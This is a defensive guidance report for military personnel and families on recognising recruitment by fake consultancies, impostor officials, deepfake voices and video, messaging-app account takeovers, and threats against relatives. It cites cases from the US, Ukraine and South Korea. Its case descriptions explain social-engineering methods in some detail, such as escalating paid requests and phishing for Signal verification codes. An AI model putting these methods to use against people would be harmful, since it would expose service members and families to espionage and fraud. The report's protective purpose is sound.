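| 12–15 August 2022 | Documents marked as controlled but unclassified | Usually $1,000 each |
| 27 September 2022 | A "third partner", or documents from an internal network | $2,000 on 11 October |
| 20 May 2023 | A meeting at a Formula 1 race overseas | A "big signing bonus" |

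The first task was an opinion paper, and neither it nor the $200 fee was likely to raise suspicion. Six days after paying, the handler asked for non-public documents, and three weeks later for classified ones. A soldier who had decided beforehand to stop at the first request for non-public material would have lost the client but handed over only the opinion paper.

Schultz agreed to continue, and the two men arranged to describe the payments as "car customization". Schultz then tried to recruit a friend, another Army intelligence analyst, who worked at the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific. The friend sent him a paper, which the handler found "too simple". An offer of consulting work can therefore come from a trusted comrade who may already be working for the handler.

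In about February 2023, after seven months of payments, he signed a memorandum acknowledging that he had to report suspicious approaches within 24 hours, but he stayed in contact with the handler. In August 2023 they discussed the arrests of two Navy sailors accused of passing information to Chinese intelligence. The handler concluded that they should be more careful and paid him another $4,500 that October.

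Police arrested Schultz in March 2024. He pleaded guilty that August, and a court later sentenced him to 84 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. He had passed on at least 92 sensitive documents and received about $42,000 in roughly 14 payments, or less than $460 per document. Neither the indictment nor the department's account of the sentence mentions AI, so the case is labelled "synthetic media not reported".

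### The evidence for AI

The 13 websites seized on 10 June 2026 are the best evidence that AI plays a part in these schemes. According to an FBI affidavit summarised by the Justice Department, from November 2023 the operators created fake consulting companies to attract current and former holders of security clearances. They used AI-generated photographs, fictitious identities and identities stolen from real people. They also used contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the companies look respectable.

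This case counts as "synthetic media confirmed", but only for the photographs, which federal investigators publicly concluded were AI-generated. The department's announcement does not say how they could tell. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI spoke more broadly of "AI-generated content", but the announcement does not say that AI wrote the advertisements, ranked the CVs or disguised anyone in an interview. It also does not say whether the photographs fooled any applicant who would otherwise have withdrawn. The operators deny that any foreign government was involved.

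The Five Eyes bulletin had appeared a week earlier and does not mention AI, although the FBI was one of the agencies behind it.

AI weakens some of the older advice. The Canadian checklist recommends searching for the origin of a profile picture and looking for spelling mistakes. Image searches fail here as they do with dating profiles, and text generators rarely make spelling mistakes. These checks still catch careless recruiters, and in 2025 Government Executive described suspected Chinese recruitment sites as low-quality. But passing the checks is little evidence that a recruiter is genuine. Checking a recruiter's career also helps little if the recruiter has stolen the identity of someone who really had that career.

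### A procedure for checking an offer

The NCSC advises serving US government employees to get permission before taking any outside work, including freelance jobs, and to have a security officer review the offer. A service member should therefore ask before writing even an unpaid trial report. The checks below give the security officer something to review, and veterans and relatives can use them on their own.

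1. Check the company. Look for it in the official business register of the country where it claims to be based, and for an address and a history that predate the advertisement. Contact the supposed recruiter through a route already known to be genuine (a second-channel check, covered in a later section). A telephone number from the company's own website is not enough, because whoever made the website also chose the number.
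2. Ask who the client is, where it is based and whether it acts for a government. If the firm will not name the client, ask it to put the other two answers in writing. This step matters most when the recruiter is a real headhunter.
3. Check the payment route before doing any work. The money should come from an account in the name of the company on the contract. Refuse cryptocurrency, payment from an unknown individual, and any request to misdescribe the payment.
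4. Get the questions in writing before a call or a report. If someone who had never served could answer them from published sources, the risk is low. If the answers depend on what the applicant has seen at work, a security officer should see the questions first.
5. Stop at the first request for non-public material, or at an offer to pay more for it. Also stop if the recruiter wants the contact kept from an employer, asks for colleagues who might help, or offers a trip to meet the client. Keep the messages and report the contact before replying.

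A failure at either of the first two steps is a good reason to turn the work down. Anything in the fifth step is a reason to report, even if the applicant has already refused. Air Force investigators also want to hear about messages that people ignored, because these reveal the recruiters' methods. The applicant should return to the relevant step whenever the client, the payer or the topic changes.

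Two approaches to reporters show how the procedure works. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a firm, supposedly in Singapore, that offered $300 per article plus unlimited bonuses. The fee looks normal, but when the sender moved to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different name, so the offer fails at the first step. In the other approach, a firm supposedly in New York sent a link to a document it wanted comments on. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information. Recipients should therefore check a company before opening its files, because some fake consultancies may be more interested in stealing passwords than in getting reports.

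### Testing it on an honest but discreet firm

Fake consultancies are harder to distinguish from honest firms that keep their clients' names confidential. Lisenbee quotes a LinkedIn message he received and regards as suspicious. It offered a call of about an hour with a client who was "researching security solutions", at a typical rate of $200–300 an hour. The message may have come from a spy, but legitimate businesses known as expert networks send very similar ones. They arrange paid calls between specialists and investors or companies, and often withhold the client's name so that competitors do not learn what the client is researching.

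Suppose an honest firm sends this message to an Army logistics sergeant. The firm passes the first step because it has a registration, a history and an office that confirms the recruiter works there. It pays from its own account. Its questions should also pass, because its client could get into legal trouble for using confidential information, so the firm has good reason to keep such information out of the call. If the sergeant refuses to answer something, the firm moves on and does not offer more money.

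Only the client's identity remains unresolved. The firm could say what kind of business the client is and state in writing that it does not act for a foreign government. It might also give the name to the security officer in confidence. If it refuses all of this, the sergeant should decline, giving up perhaps $300. A retired sergeant could reasonably take the call and stick to published information, though he must still protect any secrets he learned in service. An unnamed client does not prove that the firm is a front. If a unit treated every such firm as a front, its members would soon stop asking about these offers.

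The procedure will therefore turn away some honest work. It will also let through some patient cover companies that have a real registration, pay correctly and begin with a harmless topic. Only the fifth step protects against these. The applicant should decide where to stop before the first payment arrives, because refusing gets harder once a friendly client has paid twice and is offering ten times as much for the next report.

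## Recognising fake officials, commanders and colleagues

An impostor who passes for a general, an investigator or a messaging app's support desk can start with a request, whereas a false recruiter has to offer something first. But posing as an official is riskier than inventing a girlfriend, because a real official has an office, a published number and colleagues, so the target could check the story in a few minutes. Many of these approaches therefore try to stop the target from checking, for example with a deadline or an order to tell nobody.

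### Why rank and membership work on soldiers

Armed forces train people to act on an order first and question it later. Nearly all orders are genuine, and many come from strangers, such as a staff officer at another headquarters or an administrator who wants a form back by noon. A corporal who doubted each one would get little done. Ignoring a real colonel can also bring trouble the same day, while obeying a false one may have no visible result for months. Soldiers are used to hearing only part of a plan, so an unexplained or secret instruction sounds less strange to them than to most civilians.

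Soldiers also lower their guard with fellow service members. Comrades share phone numbers and answer questions about the unit without paperwork, and asking a comrade for proof of identity can feel like an insult. Someone who uses the right abbreviations and names the right sergeant seems to belong, although an outsider can learn both from public posts. Fake accounts in shipmates' names and calls to relatives exploit the same trust, as the next section describes.

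The evidence for this comes from individual cases rather than experiments. One of the most detailed is in Espreso's *Russian agents use false SBU identity in failed hit* (2025). A woman working for the FSB wrote to a Ukrainian veteran on social media, claiming to be an officer of the SSU (SBU in Ukrainian). She told him that an online pharmacy he had used was financing Russian forces, accused him of treason and backed this up with a forged summons. She then offered him a way out if he cooperated with the SSU, and gave him a fake application form.

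The veteran went to Kyiv and rented a flat in the complex where Serhii Filimonov, a battalion commander, supposedly lived. He watched Filimonov's car and sent photographs to the handler, who described Filimonov as a traitor guiding Russian missiles. After a mass attack on the capital, the handler told the veteran that Filimonov was responsible. The veteran collected an assault rifle from a hidden cache, and the SSU arrested him as he left the flat with the loaded rifle.

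Fear of prosecution may explain why he went along at first, but not why he later told the handler he was ready to give his life to destroy the occupiers. By then he believed he was working for his own side. The SSU has the phone with the messages and also says he was tricked, which matters because a man caught with a rifle has every reason to say so himself. The case is labelled "synthetic media not reported".

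### Russian handlers posing as Ukrainian security officers

The plot against Filimonov follows a pattern that the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) has since described. In 2026 the SSU and the police uncovered dozens of attempts to recruit Ukrainians this way. The impostors get personal data from the customer databases of online shops, which probably explains why they so often accuse people of buying medicines from a Russian website. Someone who remembers ordering pills online will find the charge easier to believe. *SSU warns of escalating 'false flag' recruitment attempts targeting Ukrainians*, an earlier warning from the agency, says that the impostors also gathered details from dating sites, and that some claimed to work for Ukraine's Defence Intelligence or its anti-corruption bureau.

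The tasks range from following a person or carrying a parcel to burning a military vehicle or building a bomb. In return, the false officer promises to have the criminal case dropped. Poland's Internal Security Agency has described Russia's use of "low-cost agents", people recruited quickly and cheaply online. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling* (2026) describes the false officers as a variant that uses invented state authority instead of money. A unit that teaches people to watch for suspiciously generous pay will therefore miss this approach.

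Sometimes the handlers demand money instead, as ordinary fraudsters posing as the SSU do, and they may send a courier to collect cash, supposedly to verify it. The SSU does not assign people tasks or send official documents through messaging apps, so a summons that arrives that way is fake, whether it comes from a spy or a fraudster and however good the signature looks.

*SSU, National Guard, Prosecutor's Office and National Police detain hitman*, from the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), describes how a Russian handler posing as SSU officers recruited a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv. The handler told him to kill Ihor Obolensky, commander of the Khartiia Corps, claiming that Obolensky worked for the enemy. As proof, the man received an AI-generated picture of Obolensky in Moscow's Red Square wearing a T-shirt with the letter Z, a symbol of Russia's invasion. The handler also arranged for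 a courier to bring a gun.

The SSU's finding makes this case "synthetic media confirmed". The picture was false evidence against the victim, meant for a man who already believed he was talking to the SSU. It did not help the handler pass for an officer. Filimonov's pursuer apparently needed no such picture, so this one may not have made much difference.

### The FBI's alerts about false senior officials

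On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that, since April, impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former senior federal or state officials, or people who knew them. The voice messages are a form of vishing, which is phishing by phone call or voice message. They may use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person and is made from recordings of them. Senior officials are easy to clone because they often speak in public.

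The first message only tried to build rapport. The sender then suggested moving to another messaging platform and sent a link, supposedly for that purpose. Such a link typically leads to malicious software or to a page that steals the victim's login. Once the attackers controlled an account, they also had its contact list. The FBI warned that they could use the list to approach the victim's colleagues, or pose as one of the contacts to ask for information or money.

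The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) moved the start of the activity back to 2023 and listed officials' relatives and personal acquaintances among the targets. The impostor usually begins with a text message about something the target knows well, and almost immediately asks to switch to an encrypted app. After the switch, the impostor may ask about trade and security negotiations, propose a meeting with the president, or mention that a company is considering the target for its board.

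The impostors in the December alert also made more practical requests, such as for passport copies, transfers to overseas banks and introductions to people the victim knew. They asked for an authentication code that would connect their own device to the victim's contact list, which meant they didn't need to build a false login page. Because they asked for money as well as discussing policy, it is hard to tell whether spies, fraudsters or both are responsible, and the FBI has not named anyone. Neither alert lists service members among the targets, but an official's contacts could easily include a general's aide or spouse.

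Some of this campaign's voice messages count as "synthetic media confirmed" because the FBI has publicly concluded that AI generated them. The FBI has not released any recordings or said how many messages used a cloned voice. In most cases the first contact was a text message, and the sender of a text needs only a believable name.

The evidence is weaker for another incident from the same period, in which impostors called and messaged senators, governors and business leaders while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI-generated voice scams impersonating government officials*, they asked for money transfers and for a list of people who might receive presidential pardons. Some recipients heard a voice like Wiles's that was "likely" AI-generated, so this case is labelled "synthetic media alleged".

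None of these cases involves a cloned military commander. In the nearest equivalent, an employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, received calls, texts and at least one voicemail in the voice of the chief executive. The company says the voicemail was a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered media that seems to show a real person), so this case is also "alleged". The employee ignored and reported the messages because they came over WhatsApp, outside the company's normal channels, and pressed for urgent action. Soldiers could use the same reasoning without having to judge whether the voice is real.

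Later FBI alerts mostly concern fraud. The FBI's September alert, *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), counted nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or about $26,000 per complaint. Most of these impostors accuse the victim of a crime and demand payment. They may keep the victim on the phone throughout and forbid them to tell family or police about the call. In October the FBI warned of cloned voices of election candidates, according to Markovic's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026). A soldier in the United States who gets a threatening call from a supposed federal agent is therefore probably dealing with an ordinary criminal.

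In July 2026 the FBI warned that fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of its senior officials to send people to copies of its site for reporting internet crime, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). The videos count as "confirmed" on the same basis as the voice messages. Victims who filed a report on a fake site gave the fraudsters material for another fraud. The real reporting centre has no social media accounts, but people who have just lost money may not know that. Soldiers and relatives should have the real site's address before they need it, so that they do not have to search for it or take it from a message.

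### The false foreign minister

In September 2024 the office of Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba. Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month, and Cardin had met him before. The two sides arranged a Zoom call. Nicolette Llewellyn, the director of Senate Security, later wrote in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek that the person on the screen looked and sounded as Kuleba had before.

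The caller gave himself away with his questions. He asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia and added, "I need to know your answer." He then asked politically charged questions about the coming US election, which Llewellyn thought were probably meant to bait the senator into commenting on a candidate. Cardin and his staff ended the call. State Department officials told Cardin it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*.

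Accounts differ on how long the deception lasted. In a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024), Cardin said it immediately became clear that the caller was not who he claimed to be. In Llewellyn's account, nobody suspected anything until the questions became strange. Her version is probably safer to teach from, since people who have been fooled have some reason to understate how long it lasted.

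This was elicitation, because the caller wanted opinions rather than documents. A recording of the committee's chair discussing missile strikes or a presidential candidate could have embarrassed him and damaged relations with Ukraine. Punchbowl News, which broke the story, reported that the FBI had opened an investigation, but these early accounts did not identify the caller. Stars and Stripes (2024) wrote that the caller was "probably" using deepfake technology. The case is labelled "synthetic media alleged" because no technical finding has been published.

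Cardin's escape is less reassuring than it seems, because the fake face and voice convinced people who had met the real foreign minister. The caller failed because he was impatient. If he had spent twenty minutes talking about shared acquaintances and let the senator volunteer his views, he might have got them. Junior soldiers are also less likely than a senator's staff to notice that a foreign minister would not ask such a question so bluntly.

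### A forged identity card and a copied website

On 17 July 2025 the South Korean security company Genians detected an attack by senders posing as a defence institution that handled identity cards for military officials. The email came from an address that closely resembled the institution's real one and asked the recipient to review a draft card. The file to download carried the recipient's name and contained malicious software that could steal data and allow remote control. Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a state-sponsored group. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) names the group as Kimsuky, which is linked to North Korea.

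The forged card was a picture file rather than a physical card. Its metadata (information in the file about how it was made) listed an AI service as the source, and a deepfake detector gave a 98% probability that it was synthetic. The metadata is the better evidence because, although attackers can alter it, they would have little reason to add a sign that their own card was fake. The case therefore counts as "synthetic media confirmed" for the picture.

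It is less clear that the picture fooled anyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Forged Military IDs Used in North Korean Phishing Attack* says that it helped to lure victims into clicking, but in Genians' reconstruction the picture reached the computer only after the recipient had opened the malicious file. If so, the request had already persuaded the recipient by looking like routine administration, and the picture served mainly to show them the draft they expected while the software installed itself.

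Emails sent on 26 and 27 March 2026 in the name of CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, tried to alarm recipients by warning that Russia was preparing a large-scale cyberattack against critical infrastructure. The senders wrote that ignoring the message could have "serious consequences", according to The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers pose as Ukraine's cyber agency to target government, businesses*. They had also copied CERT-UA's website at an address with a different ending. The Ukrinform column on the case points out that the copy had a valid security certificate, so browsers showed the usual padlock. The padlock means that the connection is encrypted, but it does not prove who owns the site.

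The Hacker News (2026) reported, from an analysis of the site, that AI probably helped to build the copy. Because this is not a firm conclusion, the label is "synthetic media alleged", and it applies only to the website. People were copying websites long before AI, and the software that took control of the computers does not depend on how the page was made.

The attack seems to have failed. CERT-UA identified only a few infected devices, all belonging personally to staff at educational institutions. CyberSerp, the group that claimed responsibility, said it had emailed a million mailboxes and compromised more than 200,000 devices. CERT-UA did not confirm this, and Paganini (2026) calls the claim unverified in *Threat actor UAC-0255 impersonate CERT-UA to spread AGEWHEEZE malware via phishing*. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but CERT-UA can count only the infections it finds, so the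 true figure may be somewhat higher than the agency's. CyberSerp claims to be Ukrainian, although The Record describes it as pro-Russian.

### False support staff and stolen accounts

The most successful campaign in this section involved no reported use of AI. On 20 March 2026 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian networks, warned that Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of individual messaging accounts around the world. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) lists military personnel among the targets, along with officials, politicians and journalists. The attackers mostly targeted users of Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

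The attackers posed as Signal's automated support service. A typical message reported a suspicious login or a data leak and asked the user to send back a verification code or PIN. Some versions added that the user should never tell anyone the code, even Signal's employees. This is normally sound advice, but here it discouraged victims from asking for help. In February, *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and its cybersecurity agency (BSI), had described the same pressure, with the false support team threatening the loss of private data unless the user acted at once.

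A victim who hands over the codes loses the account to the attacker. In another version, the attacker pretends to be one of the victim's contacts and sends a link or QR code that connects the attacker's device to the account. The victim can still use the app and may not notice that someone else is reading the messages. This can be worse for a unit than an obvious theft, because its members keep talking in chats the attacker can read.

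The Dutch military and civilian intelligence services confirmed that Dutch government employees were among the victims. They said in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) that the hackers had probably obtained sensitive information. The attackers misused ordinary features of Signal and WhatsApp rather than breaking the encryption. Even a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, was among the victims, according to CORRECTIV (2026).

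In June, the FBI and CISA attributed the campaign more precisely in *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), to FSB officers embedded with the service's border guards and to others working for Russia's military services. The impostors had also started asking for backup recovery keys, which can open a user's old messages. One of the new lures posed as a warning about account theft, mentioning a joint investigation with the US government and blaming hackers from Iran and post-Soviet countries.

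A stolen recovery key still works even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim has to generate a new key in the app's settings, but that does not recover a backup the attackers have already downloaded. A security officer should assume that the attackers have read everything in it, including what other members of the unit wrote.

After a takeover, the attackers can write to the victim's contacts from the real account. German guidance, *Phishing via Messenger-Dienste insbesondere Signal* (2026), says that they use such accounts to reach further targets. The next victim sees the right name and number and perhaps years of earlier messages. The attackers don't need a voice clone, and a check for synthetic media would find nothing because the account is genuine. Genians describes a similar method in South Korea, where attackers break into an acquaintance's less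 secure account and send the malicious file in an existing conversation.

Members of a group chat can sometimes spot a stolen account. The Dutch services advise looking for anyone who appears twice in the member list under the same or a similar name, since one entry may be the stolen account and the other a new one the owner has opened. Attackers may also rename a stolen account "Deleted account". Signal notifies the group when a member changes their name, but not when an account is really deleted, so a notification that a member's name has changed to "Deleted account" is a warning sign. If the stolen account may be the administrator's, the members should leave and start a new group.

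### Where AI made the deception

AI matters most in cases where the target had to see or hear a particular person. The last column of this table is a judgement about what the attackers could have done without AI.

| Case | Impostor's role | Synthetic media | Would it have worked without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardin call, 2024 | Former foreign minister | Alleged | Hardly, as a video call |
| Voice messages, 2023–2025 | Senior US officials | Confirmed for some messages | Less well; text messages needed no AI |
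| Forged identity card, 2025 | Defence institution | Confirmed for the picture | Probably |
| Plot against Obolensky | SSU officers | Confirmed for one picture | Probably |
| Plot against Filimonov, 2025 | SSU officer | Not reported | It apparently got as far as a loaded rifle |
| CERT-UA emails, 2026 | Emergency team | Alleged for the website | Yes, about as poorly |
| Messaging support, 2026 | Support service, then the victim's own contacts | Not reported | It apparently did, thousands of times |

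A unit that spends its whole training hour on deepfakes would leave out messages from fake support staff, the method with the largest confirmed number of victims. The attackers in the last case may have taken more accounts because they wrote to far more people, rather than because fake support staff are more persuasive than a cloned voice. Nobody has published how many people ignored them.

### Requests that should trigger a check

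A rule based on what a message requests is easier to follow than one based on suspicion of the sender. A private does not have to decide whether he doubts a general, and the rule still works when the message comes from a friend's stolen account.

For two kinds of request a check is unnecessary, because the right answer is to refuse and report:

- A login code, account PIN or backup recovery key. The FBI tells people never to give an authentication code to anyone by email, text or encrypted message, and genuine messaging support does not ask for one.
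- A secret task set by message, such as following someone, moving a parcel or damaging a vehicle. A supposed security service that sets one is an impostor or is acting outside the law.

Genuine people do make the other requests, so they call for a second-channel check:

- Moving to another app, accepting a new number for someone familiar, or connecting a device or account through a link or QR code.
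- Opening an unexpected file or installing a program, especially one that is supposed to improve security.
- Sending copies of a passport or military identity card, or someone else's contact details, or introducing the sender to a colleague.
- Paying money, whether to help a comrade or to make a legal problem disappear.
- Giving facts about people, positions, movements or equipment, or a personal view on policy that the caller insists on hearing now.

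An instruction to hide the contact from the chain of command, or to stay on the line until the matter is settled, should prompt a check, whatever else the person asks for. Some real work is secret, but a real officer can name someone authorised to confirm it.

Applying these rules to every message would bring a headquarters to a halt, since staff officers send each other files and phone numbers all day. A workable limit is to apply the second list in full to personal phones, private email and commercial apps, and within official systems only when the request is unusual for the sender. If a soldier received five such requests a week and each check took three minutes, checking would take 15 minutes a week. Urgent orders are harder to handle because an impostor will also claim to be in a hurry, so a unit that sends them over a commercial app needs to agree in advance on a quick way to confirm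 them.

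## Recognising approaches to families

People posing as officials also contact wives and mothers, who are less able to check whether the caller is real. Some want information or help from the relative herself. Others use her to pressure the service member, who will worry about a threatened family wherever he is posted.

People who want information tend to send friendly messages or offers of help, which relatives may not see as hostile. A threat is easy to recognise, but relatives can rarely tell who sent it or whether the sender could carry it out.

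### The Navy's notices during the war with Iran

After the war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, the Department of the Navy issued a warning on 17 April about spear phishing and social media contact aimed at personnel and families. It advised readers to look out for urgency, flattery and vague terms. These signs are more useful for spotting mass mailings than tailored messages, because a sender who knows the ship's name and the children's school does not need to be vague.

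On 19 August the Department of the Navy added doxing, harassment and accounts impersonating shipmates. Such an account could fool a spouse more easily than the sailor, since the spouse may know a shipmate's name from the sailor's stories but never have met him. The department also wanted reports of strangers who ask about ship movements, deployment dates or leaders' schedules. Families discuss homecoming dates all the time, so the question alone is weak evidence. It matters more when nobody in the family group has met the person asking.

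Neither notice mentions AI or gives any figures. Task & Purpose's *Sailors and Marines advised to hide military ties on social media* notes that the acting Navy secretary cited "recent events" in August without specifying them. A Navy official quoted in The Washington Times (2026) did not identify the threats behind the notice. The Navy evidently believes its families are targets, but outsiders cannot tell how many relatives have received a suspicious message or found an imposter account.

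### Threats that named spouses and children

A Military Times report of 29 May, carried by Army Times (2026), describes the threats in more detail. Sarah Streyder runs the Secure Families Initiative, a nonprofit for military families, and is married to a member of the Space Force stationed overseas. She said that families in at least three services had received threats by email, social media and text message, starting a few weeks after the first US strikes. The senders named spouses and children and gave their home addresses, schools and temporary locations. Some threats seemed to go to anyone who had served in the region, while others mentioned a service member's suspected part in particular operations.

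Streyder said the senders appeared to be connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. She is the only source for this link. The families declined to speak to the reporter, and neither the Pentagon nor Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, immediately answered questions. The threats are better supported, because the Navy described the same combination of threats and doxing three months later.

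Investigators have confirmed a similar incident involving troops rather than families. In late April, some service members in Bahrain received WhatsApp messages saying that Iranian missile units knew their identities. A group called Handala claimed responsibility, and Navy investigators confirmed that they and the FBI were investigating the messages. Rempfer (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers sent menacing texts to US service members*, reports that most observers believe Handala has ties to Iranian intelligence, though it may not take direct orders. This makes Iranian involvement in the threats to families more plausible but does not show that the same people sent them.

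Someone who names a child's school in a threat may have looked it up or bought the information, even though the detail makes them seem close by. Central Command has confirmed receiving several reports that adversaries use commercial location data to target or watch US personnel in the region. A spokesperson for Navy investigators, quoted in Caspian Post's *Iran-Linked Hackers Send Threats to US Marines*, said that such threat campaigns generally aim to create fear and do not indicate a credible physical threat. Nobody can identify the exceptions from the text alone, so relatives should report any message that contains an address or names a school to the police or base security at once.

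Relatives received similar messages in January 2020, when the United States sent extra troops to Kuwait. International Business Times' *Cyber Warfare Still A Looming Threat From Iran* attributed them to Iranian cyber actors and described most as merely obnoxious, though some were direct threats. None of these accounts reports the use of synthetic media.

### Russian hackers posing as Islamic State

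Families have been wrong before about who was threatening them. On 10 February 2015 Angela Ricketts, an Army wife in Colorado, got a Facebook message from a group calling itself CyberCaliphate, which claimed to belong to Islamic State. The senders wrote that they knew everything about her, her husband and her children. Four other military wives received threats the same morning. One of them, Liz Snell, flew home from her husband's retirement ceremony and took her children to a hotel for two nights.

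An Associated Press investigation, published in CBS News' *Russian Threatened American Military Wives By Posing As IS Hackers*, traced the threats to Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group. A security company had given the AP a list of 4,700 Gmail addresses the group had targeted. Reporters found that the hackers were trying to break into the wives' mailboxes at about the time of the threats. An analyst at another security company said that Fancy Bear and CyberCaliphate overlapped so often that a link was almost certain. In October 2018, the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed both names as associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

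The link between the two groups is therefore well supported. The evidence about the five messages is more circumstantial, because it depends on timing and shared targets, and the British list does not mention the wives. Two US senators, Gardner and Wyden (2018), qualified the claim with "if substantiated" when they asked the attorney general to investigate. They thought the case could be the first public evidence of influence operations aimed specifically at American military families. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied being behind hacks of Western targets.

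The attackers used a frightening name and did not need AI. CNN had quoted all five women in a story about CyberCaliphate a few weeks earlier, and several gave further interviews after the threats. Ricketts later concluded that the hackers had picked outspoken women to get as much coverage as possible. Spouses who appear in the media therefore have more reason than others to expect such messages. The case also calls for caution about who is behind the threats of 2026, since a sender who claims to be Iranian or mentions the war could be someone else.

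### False news of an injury

In 2007 a young-sounding woman with an American accent phoned a military spouse and said she was from the Red Cross. She said the spouse's husband had been hurt in Iraq and flown to a hospital in Germany. She claimed that doctors could not start treatment until the spouse verified his Social Security number and date of birth. The American Red Cross' *New scam targeting military spouses* (2007) adds that the caller never gave the husband's name. The missing name was the best clue, because someone with a real patient's paperwork would know it.

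The spouse in the Stars and Stripes (2007) case recognised the scam and gave the caller nothing. Seymour Johnson Air Force Base's *New scam targets military spouses* (2007) treats the calls as attempted identity theft and says it is hard to know how many spouses received one. Nobody publicly linked the callers to a foreign intelligence service or reported that they used synthetic media.

An intelligence service could use the same story and ask about the husband's unit instead of his Social Security number. The story leaves a spouse little time to think, because any delay seems to hurt her husband. A later section compares calls like this one with the military's own procedure for notifying relatives. The call may be a crime even if the spouse reveals nothing, because a 2004 US law, described in Today's *Military families the target of 'Red Cross scam'*, makes it an offence to give false information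 about a service member's death, injury, capture or disappearance during a war.

### Relatives of prisoners and the missing

Ukrainian families get calls from people who may really be holding their son or husband. Shurmakevych (2025) reported in *Russian military calls families of Ukrainian POWs to force them to cooperate* that Russian services call straight after a capture, while the family is in shock. On 27 August 2026, the SSU described a rise in such approaches and said the services also use messaging apps and video calls, sometimes with the prisoner present. They ask for unit locations, troop and equipment routes, and other soldiers' contact details. Some callers immediately demand sabotage or a killing.

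These callers may say openly that they work for Russia, in which case they are coercing the family without impersonating anyone. They promise to treat the prisoner well and put him on a list for exchange. The SSU says that a relative's cooperation affects neither his treatment nor his exchange. Outsiders cannot check this, but it fits the captor's incentives. Releasing the prisoner would end the captor's leverage over the family, so the captor has a reason to keep a man whose relatives are cooperating.

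Other callers pretend to be someone who can help:

- Supposed Russian officials offer a place on an exchange list for money. The Ukrainian government body responsible for prisoners reported a sharp increase in fraud against families in the Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War's *Useful information from the Coordination Headquarters for families of prisoners of war* (2026). It says that no intermediary can influence an exchange.
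- Supposed volunteers and human rights groups invite families into closed chats. Ukraine's Ombudsman (2026) attributes these groups to Russian services, which collect data, make families dependent on them, and then blackmail them. Some such organisations claim access to places of detention and ask for official documents, according to The Odessa Journal's *Coordination Headquarters*.
- Supposed Russian journalists offer a video call with the prisoner. Sereda, in *Relatives of prisoners of war and those missing in action*, reports that the people behind these offers may gain remote access to the relative's phone and bank account.

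Ukrinform's *Coordination Headquarters warns POWs’ relatives about increased scammer activity* describes callers who posed as Russian exchange officials and urged relatives to send electronic appeals to government bodies and international organisations. They were probably trying to turn the families' distress into political pressure. A relative who had learned to refuse requests for money and military information might well have agreed, because the callers asked for neither.

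Ordinary criminals also target these families. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's (SSU) *SSU detains fraudster*, a man in Kharkiv posed as an SSU officer, told a soldier's wife that her husband was a prisoner, and tried to get $10,000 from her. Her husband had died, but his body had not been returned. In another region, prosecutors suspect four women of posing as military finance staff and promising extra payments to relatives of missing soldiers. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine's *Extorted money from the families of missing defenders* says the suspects found the relatives' contact details openly online.

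The genuine search for a missing man depends on details from his family. The Coordination Headquarters asks relatives to enter his call sign, photograph, tattoos and the circumstances of his disappearance in a personal account on its website. Released prisoners may recognise him from these details, so advising families to reveal nothing could make him harder to find. It is safer to tell them to enter the details only on the official site, at an address they already have, and not to give them to anyone who calls or writes.

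### Altered pictures and cloned voices

The closest thing to a documented intelligence case of AI being used against relatives involves photographs. Artur Dobroserdov, Ukraine's commissioner for missing persons, said in Ukrinform's *Dobroserdov* that Russians had photographed a prisoner sitting at a table and used AI to swap in the faces of up to four other men. He said they found the people searching for those men on Telegram, sent them the pictures and started a conversation. The case depends on his word, so it counts as "synthetic media alleged". Families who compare pictures may notice the same table and pose with different faces.

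Criminals use a similar trick for ransom. According to Red Hot Cyber's *AI-Generated Scams* (2025), the FBI has warned that these criminals alter public photographs to fake kidnappings, and that some choose their subjects from missing-person notices. An altered picture of a captive may therefore come from them rather than from a foreign intelligence service.

Cloned voices of relatives appear mainly in fraud. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) recounts how Sharon Brightwell, an American, answered a call in July 2025 that displayed her daughter's number and heard what sounded like her daughter's voice. *Deepfake Attacks on Ukrainians* (Sud.ua, 2026) reports that fraudsters in Ukraine imitate the voices of relatives and military personnel to get money, and that a few seconds of speech from social media can be enough to make a clone. Both accounts are classed as "alleged".

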